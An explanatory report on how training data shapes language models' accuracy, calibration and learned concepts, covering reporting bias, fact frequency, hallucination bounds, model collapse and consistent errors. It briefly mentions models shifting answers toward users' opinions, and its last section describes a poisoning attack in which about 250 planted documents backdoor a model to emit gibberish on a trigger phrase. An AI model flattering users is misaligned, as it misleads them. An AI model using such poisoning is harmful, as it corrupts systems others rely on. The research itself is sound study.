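# How training data shapes the reliability and concepts of learned AI systems, and how far different systems agree

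## How a model depends on its training data

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. Its developers start with a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and run an algorithm that changes them step by step until the function fits the examples. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, learns mostly from text, including web pages, books and computer code. An image-captioning model learns from pictures and the words people put beside them. A model's training distribution is the range of examples it learns from and how often each kind occurs.

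During training, a model gets all its information about the world from its training data. If it later gives the correct boiling point of ethanol, the data contained that information, either directly or through other facts. The choice of data therefore affects which questions the model answers correctly, which mistakes it repeats, and which categories it uses to sort its inputs. Researchers can study these effects one property of the data at a time, or they can train models on different records of the same world and measure how far the models agree.

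### From world to records to model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a model's dependence on its data as a chain in which an observation function turns the state of a world into data, and the network turns the data into outputs. In one of the paper's examples, the recognition of handwritten digits, the world includes a person with a pen who means to draw a seven. Digitisation reduces the drawing to a grid of 28 by 28 grey values, which is all the network receives. The order of the pen strokes is lost, except for what can be inferred from the finished shape.

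For text, the observation function is mostly people deciding what to write down, and people leave out what everyone knows. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compared how often phrases appear in about a trillion words of web text with how often the things they describe happen. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. Plane crashes are mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile travelled in the United States. Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch reporting bias and trace it to two habits of good communication: leaving out what the reader can infer, and talking about what interests people.

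Captions show the same habits. Someone who posts a photograph of a crowd at a match writes that they are at the game, not how many people are there. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, actually describe a spatial relation such as "left of". The paper also reports tests of 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open model that matches images to text. More data and larger networks did not improve its answers about left and right or before and after. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help either, which suggests that speakers of those languages leave out the same things. Asking for the missing information did change what people wrote. Under a standard captioning instruction, 2 captions in 100 contained a negation and 2 a relation in time; when the instruction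 requested both, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Some closed models did far better on the spatial questions (OpenAI's o1 got 97.6% right), but their training data is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the quantity or the selection of data made the difference.

Text can imply facts that it never states. People rarely write that humans have two legs, but "both my legs hurt" implies it, as Gordon and Van Durme observe. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on the typical colours of objects and found that very large ones, with no access to images, overcame some of the reporting bias that smaller ones amplify. The harm from omitting a fact therefore depends on how much the rest of the text reveals about it.

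A model depends on whose writing is in its training data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open text collections for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. In one of them, RedPajama, their classifier found it in 0.007% of documents. The true share may be even lower, because native speakers who checked a sample from another collection recognised features of the variety in fewer than half of the documents the classifier had picked out. Developers also filter what they collect, and most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues examined were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language. *AboutMe* (2024) describes a similar test on websites whose owners say who they are. "Quality" filters removed pages at different rates depending on the writer's role and occupation, because they favoured certain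 topics.

Training text also contains errors. Gordon and Van Durme used a program that extracts general claims from text. From one body of sources, it extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. Some of the 126 may come from fiction or from sentences the program misread. Still, they make up about 28% of the claims on a question settled centuries ago, which suggests that a system learning from text can encounter many false statements even about well-established facts.

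### What the training objective rewards

Most language models are first trained to predict the next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the model uses the preceding text to assign a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" most of the probability. Training penalizes the model using the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, the loss for that token is about 0.11 nats. If it gave a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6 nats.

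Suppose that 100 training documents answer some question, 70 of them with A and 30 with B, and that nothing else in the documents separates the two groups. If the model gives A the probability q, its average loss on the answer is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

| Probability given to A | Probability given to B | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
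| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

The slope of L is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7, so a model minimizes L by reproducing the split in the documents. L does not depend on which answer is true. Even if A is true, a model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has a loss more than twice the minimum. If B is true, the model in the top row is almost exactly right but has by far the highest loss.

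The same holds for any other split. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains why. The logarithmic loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true frequencies minimise it, and here those are the frequencies in the text. The objective has no term that refers to the world, so truth affects training only through the text. Where writers mostly get a matter right, a model that matches them mostly gets it right too.

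The answer a user sees also depends on how the system chooses from the probabilities. A system that always picks the most likely answer will say A every time. Chatbots normally do something closer to drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, which would produce B in three conversations out of ten.

### What forms inside the model

For a single repeated question, a model could match the frequencies of the answers by counting them. But the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so almost any long passage a model is given in use is new, and a table of past continuations would have no entry for it. The network instead computes a representation of the input, which is a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in large models. Inputs with similar continuations get similar lists. For example, "The capital of France is" and "The French government sits in"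 should get similar lists, so that what the network learns from one phrase also applies to the other.

Researchers find out what a representation contains by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one given property from its numbers. For instance, they could label a thousand film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and check whether a weighted sum of the numbers predicts the label on new reviews. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A high score means that the property is decodable from the network's internal numbers, in the wording of the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but it does not establish that the network uses the property. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also reports a concern that a complex probe may learn things that play no part in the network's own computation.

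A world model is internal structure that mirrors the states of a domain and the rules by which they change. Li and colleagues' definition covers only the states, which they illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. If some simple function of the network's representation gives the robot's position on a floor plan, the network contains a model of the room. To exclude trivial cases, they count the model as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw images gives the position, and as causal only if the robot's movements depend on the model.

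A concept can also be as small as a way of grouping or ordering things that a model represents and uses to produce its outputs. Li and colleagues discuss a well-known case from 2017, a network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to order texts from negative to positive. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network generated negative reviews, and when they held it at one, it generated positive ones. A later analysis raised doubts about how much the neuron matters for prediction but did not settle the question.

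Data alone does not determine which concepts or world models a system learns. The numbers 2, 4, 8 fit the rule "double each time", which gives 16 next. They also fit n² − n + 2, which gives 14. A learner that predicts 16 has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the same data equally well. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) offers a theory in which whether a network learns a world model depends on a bias towards low complexity, together with the training task and the network's architecture.

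### Accuracy, calibration and truth-tracking

People who call a model reliable may mean that it is accurate or that it is well calibrated. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

Next-token prediction pushes a model towards calibrated estimates of what documents will say. The 0.7 in the example is a well-calibrated estimate that a document will say A, but Aboulalaâ insists that this entails nothing about the chance that A is true. Yet in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found something close to calibration about truth in practice. They sampled many answers to each question, counted "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer, and took the share of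 the most common answer as the model's confidence. On four question sets, models trained only on next-token prediction were right about as often as this confidence implied, provided they answered without first reasoning step by step. The two positions are compatible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that training produces good confidence estimates when the data is representative of the task. The data probably is representative, or nearly so, for quiz questions and school mathematics. On a subject where most writers share a mistake, the same training would make a model confidently wrong.

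Calibration is also a weaker property than it seems. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster can be calibrated by announcing a 70% chance of rain every morning. This forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella, because it is the same on wet days and dry ones. It lacks truth-tracking, which means giving answers that are right and that would have been different if the facts had been different.

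The idea of sensitivity comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, abridged from a 1981 book, proposed that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. This condition is now known as sensitivity. A companion condition requires that they would believe it if it were true. Nozick borrows a case to show why sensitivity alone is not enough. A dictator is killed, and the first editions of the newspapers report it, but then all the media falsely deny it. One reader goes on believing the truth only because they happen to miss the denials, which would have persuaded them. Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, chiefly because it implies that people can know they have hands without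 knowing that no demon is deceiving them about it. That objection gives little reason not to measure sensitivity in a model's answers.

If A is true in the example of the 100 documents, a model that answers A is accurate. Whether it also tracks the truth depends on how the 70 authors came to write A. If they checked, most of them would have written B if B had been true, and the model would have answered B. If they copied A from one another, or wrote it because it sounded right, the model would answer A either way. Distinguishing these cases requires some knowledge of where the documents came from, or an experiment that changes the facts and the records together, because the model's answer matches the answer key in both cases.

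Developers rarely release a model trained only to predict the next token. They train it further on people's ratings of its answers, or on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. This is also training data, but ratings record what somebody liked, whereas checks record whether the result was right.

Such training can change all three properties, sometimes in different directions. It can raise accuracy. Methods based on ratings have reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers, according to earlier work cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). But calibration often gets worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on checkable mathematics improved its reasoning but raised its calibration error on competition problems from 0.312 to 0.362.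 Poor calibration comes partly from what developers reward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that the automatic judges used in place of human raters often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. According to Kalai and colleagues, most tests also score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. Ratings can also weaken truth-tracking, so that answers vary with the user's opinion instead of the facts. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes models that shift their confidence towards what the user believes.

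Two developers can thus train on very different records of the same world, which may differ in language, decade or raters. How do these differences change the resulting models, and what stays the same because the data comes from the same world? Part of the second question can be measured by comparing the representations of separately trained models. Another part is mathematical, because some kinds of data leave an answer undetermined however much of it there is.

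## How often, and in how many forms, a fact appears

Many web pages mention that Dante came from Florence, while a minor poet's birthplace may appear on only one. Training on a document that states a fact changes a model's parameters slightly, so the fact usually has to appear several times before the model can recall it. The number of times needed depends partly on how the documents word the fact and what surrounds it.

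### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect of repetition in models whose training text was public. For each question in two quiz collections, they counted the training documents that named both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand. These counts overstate how often the fact appears. When the researchers read a sample of 300 matched documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

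Rare facts might be harder for reasons other than their rarity. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents that matched a selection of questions. This removed about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the first model had mostly failed on those too. The number of matching documents therefore appears to affect accuracy, although the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps.

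Collecting text from other sources may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the quiz questions by number of matching documents in five text collections, and the rankings were nearly the same (correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). Developers who gather their text separately can therefore expect their models to lack many of the same facts. Larger models did better, but they estimated that a model like BLOOM would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts through size alone. Giving the model relevant documents along with the question worked better.

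More recent open models still do better on facts that appear often in text. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tested several small models on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. OLMo-2-1B answered 74% of questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together in text, but only 13.9% of all questions. Outsiders cannot count how often facts appear in the training text of the leading commercial models, because that text is secret.

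Some of the failures occur because a common answer displaces a rare one. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text collection that mentions Brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as Brand B's blue ones. A model can predict most of this text well by learning that shoes are red, whatever the brand. On PopQA, the base version of Qwen3-8B gave the right answer first for only 16% of questions, but had it among its most likely answers for 37%. Further training on correct answers raised the 16% to 39%. Training that also lowered the probability of the model's most likely wrong answers raised it to 49%.

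### Adding and removing documents

A more precise experiment changes a few documents and repeats only part of the training. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) did this with OLMo 2, whose developers published its training text and copies of the model saved at many points in training. The researchers had the model complete sentences such as "The capital city of Greece is" by choosing from a list, and looked for facts it began to answer correctly between one saved copy and the next. They then went back to the earlier copy, replaced some of the training documents that came after it, and trained again.

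In the first test, the researchers replaced every document in that stretch of training that named both the subject and the answer of a chosen fact, between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always picking the most common answer. When they replaced every document that named either the subject or the answer, between 17% and 44% of the documents, accuracy was no better than that baseline.

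They also ran the experiment in reverse, moving documents about chosen facts from the next stretch of training into the current one. The model then learned more of these facts early, but not all of them, even though in the original run it had answered every one correctly after the next stretch.

Exam-style questions are harder to reduce to a pair of names, so the researchers found relevant documents by keyword search. Replacing these documents lowered the larger model's accuracy on a set of science questions from 81% to 51%. Guessing would give about 25%. In a separate test on questions the model had not yet learned, adding such documents raised accuracy from 12% to 59%.

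Adding documents about a fact therefore makes learning it more likely but does not guarantee it, and removing them does not always prevent it. Some of the knowledge that remained after removal may have come from earlier training, which the researchers left unchanged, or from chains of documents that link the subject to the answer through a third name. Their searches also missed some documents and picked up irrelevant ones. When they used GPT-5 to check the matched documents, it classified between 10% and 61% of them, depending on the test, as containing enough information to answer the question. Each experiment covered only 150 to 500 early training steps, so the effect on a fully trained model could differ.

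### Wording, context and direction

A model can memorise a text without being able to use the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, then taught them to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had a single biography, the models could reproduce the biographies but answered almost none of the test questions. They answered most of them when each person had several biographies that varied in wording and sentence order.

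Probes suggested that a model trained on a single biography of a person can learn to predict the person's employer from the exact sentences that come before it, so a question containing only the name doesn't provide enough information. They also suggested that when the sentences vary, the name is the only reliable clue, so the model learns to associate the employer with the name.

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, studied variety with even simpler data. Their facts were 100 pairs of symbols, which they inserted into sequences from ten templates, each with its own background pattern. Each fact appeared in one to nine of the templates during training, and the researchers tested whether the model could complete it in the others. Facts that appeared in more templates took longer to learn. But for some kinds of template, the model never learned to complete facts in new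 templates if they had appeared in very few, however long it trained. Medium variety worked best when training was short. When the researchers gave the network the input and output layers of a model trained on varied data, the remaining layers learned to generalise from the same low-variety data, which showed that the network was capable of a better solution.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI found a similar benefit, described in its 2025 report on Kimi K2, a large open model. Training ten times on the original factual text gave 24% accuracy on a set of short factual questions, while training once on each of ten rewritten versions of it gave 29%. Word choice within a document also matters. Gottesman and colleagues found that models learn a fact better from text that names the people or things involved than from text that refers to them as "the team" or "she".

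Models can also fail to recall a fact in the reverse of the order in which they learned it, a limit known as the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as "X is the composer of Y". When asked who composed Y, the models were no more likely to answer X than a random name. GPT-4 showed the same asymmetry with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Most text about Tom Cruise's mother mentions Cruise first, so next-token prediction gives a model much more practice at predicting the mother's name from the son's than the reverse.

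Models easily reverse such statements when given them in the prompt, so the problem lies in recall. Lampinen and colleagues found the same contrast in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2025. A model trained on both orders doesn't have this problem, so the asymmetry may never show for a famous fact.

### Facts that appear once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that models trained only to predict text have a minimum error rate on facts that hardly ever recur in the training data. "Hallucinate" here means to produce a plausible falsehood.

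The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a collection contains many statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of the statements are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If you pick a statement at random, there is a 20% chance that no other statement in the collection gives that person's birthday. Nearly the same is true of the next statement added, so there is about a 20% chance that it will be about someone new.

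A model cannot work out birthdays it has not seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. Yet if it imitates the text well, it will state birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as the text does, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. It could make these errors even if it remembered every birthday it had seen, including those it saw only once. The number of facts that appear only once gives an estimate of how many are missing from the text.

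Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question no other example answers. m is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ), which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in a narrower sense than usual, comparing how often answers occur in the training text with how often the model produces them, but only for answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m. Training on the cross-entropy loss tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, scaling all those probabilities up or down would lower the loss.

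If s is 20% and δ is zero, the formula gives these minimum error rates for birthdays:

| Birthday statements in the training text | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The minimum is close to 20% only when the collection is very large. It is also an average that gives more weight to people whose birthdays come up often.

The result depends on strong assumptions: the training text contains no errors or contradictions, each fact can be written in only one way, and test questions appear with the same frequencies as in training. Most importantly, the facts must be arbitrary, so that knowing some doesn't help with the others. This excludes arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original bound, in its general form, guarantees nothing when there are too many training documents relative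 to the plausible statements they leave out.

Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for models to invent references to books and articles, since most real references appear many times, but models have been notorious for it. BLOOM was also 25% accurate on facts with around ten matching documents, so real models can make far more errors than the statistical minimum.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with very simple models that predict each item in a list of film facts from the item before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which is why the share of false statements could stay below the share of facts that appeared only once.

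Miao and Kearns then deliberately made miscalibration worse by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This made the models overconfident about facts they had seen, so they produced fewer new combinations. False statements fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight setups. Developers usually remove duplicates from training text, but Miao and Kearns argue against always doing so.

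A model can also avoid these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts text poorly, because people seldom write down that they don't know something. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They expect a model trained only to predict text to hallucinate, but think later training could remove the hallucinations.

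But most tests encourage guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The researchers propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. For example, a right answer could earn 1 point, a wrong one lose 9, and "I don't know" score 0. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is then p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

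Models differ a lot in how often they decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about a wide range of subjects, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave correct descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama gave false ones 30% of the time and Gemma 59%, almost entirely because Llama declined more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. Declining that often makes a model much less useful if it could have answered many of them.

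### Judging by familiarity

When a model guesses, it may pick the more familiar name. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France appears about three times as often in OLMo 2's training text. They trained small, 163-million-parameter models on ordinary text plus some sentences that compared countries correctly. At many points in training, they checked whether the number of times each country had appeared so far, the order of the two names in the question, or the countries' real areas best predicted the model's choices.

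The models went through three phases, favouring first the country with more mentions, then whichever name came first (or last) in the question, and finally the country that was actually larger. Favouring the country with more mentions is a reasonable start, because larger countries tend to get more mentions. But early in training, the largest version of OLMo 2, with 32 billion parameters, also favoured the item with more mentions on eight of nine kinds of question that asked for the *smaller* item, where that choice is usually wrong.

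The phases depended on the training data. When comparison sentences made up at most 0.01% of the text, the small models never got beyond choosing by position. At 0.1% they went through all three phases, and at 1% they skipped the second. Training on text selected to mention all countries about equally often nearly eliminated the first phase, and the models learned to compare areas sooner. The selected text also covered different topics, which may explain part of the effect.

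Models trained on natural text alone needed to be larger to learn to compare countries' areas. The versions of OLMo 2 with 13 and 32 billion parameters learned to do this, but those with 1 and 7 billion never did. The preference for familiar names weakened during training but did not disappear. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the country with more mentions.

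### Training on text written by models

Evening out the mentions helped these models, but training on text that other models wrote tends to make rare things rarer. Suppose that one in a thousand documents mentions some fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, if the next model trains only on the new documents, neither it nor its successors can recover the fact. If ten in every thousand documents mention the fact, the chance of losing it this way is less than 1 in 20,000.

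Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, named this process model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for several generations. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive or meaningless text. The damage was much smaller when each generation's training data included 10% of the original articles.

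Replacing nearly all the human text in every generation is an extreme case. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared it with adding each generation's output to a growing collection that keeps all the original text. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation if the data accumulates. In their experiments with language models that wrote children's stories, the loss rose when new text replaced the old, but not when all the text stayed in the collection. However, the loss is an average over all text, so it could stay almost the same even if a model lost many rare facts.

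## Random errors and consistent errors in the training text

On well-known subjects, a model's training text usually contains many answers to the same question, and some of them are wrong. On an isolated question, a model does best by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the text, as in the earlier example of 100 documents. But in a subject like arithmetic, the right answers follow from the same few rules, while the wrong ones may have nothing in common. A model that learned the rules might give right answers a probability higher than their frequency in the text.

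In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) looked for such a preference in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The main training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. In one version of the text, a program made random errors by replacing a step with a plausible but wrong result. In another, all the errors in a given type of problem came from one false rule.

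The expression 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error might give 2x + 11, with an unrelated mistake in the next problem. A consistent error, such as using the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c, gives 2x + 5 and leads to the same kind of mistake in every problem with brackets.

### Measuring the preference

For each problem, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error program could have written and calculated

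share = P(c) / [P(c) + P(f₁) + … + P(fₙ)].

Here P(c) is the probability that the model gives to the correct solution, and P(f₁) to P(fₙ) are the probabilities it gives to the n wrong ones. Half of the solutions in the training text are correct, so a model that only matches frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5, however it divides the other 0.5 among the wrong ones.

The largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, assigned the correct solution a higher probability than the incorrect one in 59.0% of cases when the errors were random. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. It was below 50% because the false rule produced shorter solutions, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities.

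Krestnikov also trained models on a second text, in which each problem appeared with only one solution, right or wrong. There the preference against random errors appeared in smaller models too:

| Parameters | Random errors, each problem solved both ways | Random errors, each problem solved once | False rule, each problem solved once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
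| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

A model that cannot do the mathematics gives some probability to many wrong solutions, which lowers its share, so the low figures in the second column don't mean that small models prefer errors. In a related set of problems, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64.1%, instead of the expected 100%, even after training on correct solutions alone. A weak preference in the small models could therefore have gone unnoticed.

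Researchers more often compare the correct solution with just one wrong solution. This makes the preference look much larger than it is. Suppose that a problem has ten possible random errors, and that a model with no preference divides half of the probability equally among them:

| | Ten possible random errors | One false rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct solution | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of each wrong solution | 0.05 | 0.50 |
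| Correct solution's share against one wrong solution | 91% | 50% |
| Correct solution's share against all wrong solutions | 50% | 50% |

When the errors are random, the model appears to favour the correct solution, but only because each wrong solution gets a small part of the probability. In Krestnikov's experiment, the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one in 87.4% of pairs with random errors. The correct solution's share of the probability averaged 77.6% against a single wrong solution. Measured from 50%, these figures overstate the model's preference three- to fourfold.

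How probability is divided among wrong answers still matters when a system always picks the most likely answer. A correct solution can be the most likely one with much less than half of the probability if the rest is split among different wrong solutions. When the models with 86 million parameters wrote out their most likely solutions, 52.8% were correct after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a false rule.

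Consistent errors gain more influence than random errors from being common. When 60% of the solutions in the text followed the false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters favoured the wrong solution in 72% of pairs. This rose to 90% of pairs when 80% of the solutions followed the rule. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one wrong solution. With four random errors for every correct solution, a larger model's share of correct solutions was still 36%, compared with the 20% that frequency matching would give.

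### Errors that a model can predict

A model can predict the wrong answers that a false rule produces from the problem itself, unlike random errors. To test whether this predictability was the important difference, Krestnikov used errors that varied from problem to problem but followed a hidden pattern. The wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the product plus an offset from a fixed table of ten offsets. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset. In harder versions, the sum of two or three last digits determined it. In another version, the error depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned this pattern.

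At 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.9% against random errors and 54.8% against the pattern that the models couldn't learn. It was about 49% against the patterns of intermediate difficulty and 43.4% against the easiest. The gap between random errors and the easiest pattern persisted in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. Krestnikov compared the correct solution with the same set of possible errors each time, so their number does not explain the gap.

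The correct solution still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong solution that the pattern selected, so this doesn't show that these models came to prefer the false system. The low share came from the other wrong solutions in the set, and the models' predictions about the mathematics may simply have been less certain. The versions of the text also contained different problems. The safest reading is that models lose their small preference for the truth when the errors are predictable.

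Other work on flawed training data supports the same conclusion. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that text-generating models are largely insensitive to random errors, but warns that structured errors would compete with the correct pattern. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer of models trained on worked reasoning. The models tolerated many isolated errors, such as a single miscalculation, but even a few logical errors that corrupted every later step did serious harm.

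### The failure of the compression explanation

Krestnikov's original explanation was that training favours whatever has the shortest description. The rules of algebra are short, and a model that knows them can predict every correct solution. Random errors have no short description, so a model would have to store each one separately. A consistent false rule is about as short as the true one, which would explain why training does not clearly favour the true one.

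If this were right, complicating the false system should strengthen the preference for the truth. Krestnikov first replaced the single false rule with up to ten, assigned to problems at random. In models with 3.5 million parameters, going from one false rule to ten raised the correct solution's win rate in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 88%, but lowered its share against all the wrong solutions from 47.9% to 38.7%.

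The other experiment used a false rule that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against a single wrong solution rose steadily from 55.6% to 71.8% as the number of constants increased. Against all the wrong solutions, it stayed between 51% and 53% for the rules with 4, 16 and 64 constants. In both experiments, the apparent support for compression came from the pairwise test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one.

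The rule with one constant is also the only consistent false rule in the study that did clearly worse than the truth. The correct solution's share against this rule was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and above 50% at every model size. Under the compression account, this rule should have done best because it was the easiest to store. Krestnikov leaves open which of the rule's properties caused this result.

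The latest version of the paper, from November 2026, therefore withdraws three claims Krestnikov made in March: that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, that it exists in models of every size, and that a consistent false rule beats the truth. Compression remains a possible explanation, but these experiments provide no evidence that it is the cause.

### Popular misconceptions

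Outside mathematics, a mistake that many people share is most like a consistent false rule. If everyone who gets a question wrong gives the same wrong answer, that answer gets all the probability that would otherwise be spread across different wrong answers.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions published in 2022, tests for mistakes of this kind. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) gives the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis as an example. TruthfulQA's designers called such false answers imitative falsehoods, because the model is imitating its training text. Larger models trained on similar text do not necessarily avoid them, since they also learn the misconceptions better.

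High scores on TruthfulQA are weak evidence that models have stopped repeating misconceptions. Recent models score close to the human baseline on a revised version from 2025, which offers one right and one wrong answer to each question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) showed that the wording gives many answers away. A simple classifier using only features such as length and the number of negations told right answers from wrong ones 68.9% of the time, without seeing the questions. A small language model trained on the answers alone had earlier reached 83%. Right answers to questions about misconceptions are often denials, so a word like "not" is a useful clue. Namjoo and colleagues removed the most revealing questions, which left 476 of 790. The questions have also been public for years, and models may have trained on them.

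Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, studied whether a model judges statements by truth or by plausibility at different points in training. They gave saved copies of the open model OLMo 3 some examples of obviously true and obviously false statements, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that judges by how true a statement sounds will get these wrong. Accuracy rose and fell sharply from one saved copy to another, although scores on ordinary tests were stable. Wen and colleagues suspect that a model learns both ways of judging, and that the text it has seen recently affects which one it uses.

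### False documents written on purpose

Someone who wants a model to learn a falsehood can deliberately make the errors consistent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents an attacker would need for a simpler goal, teaching a model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

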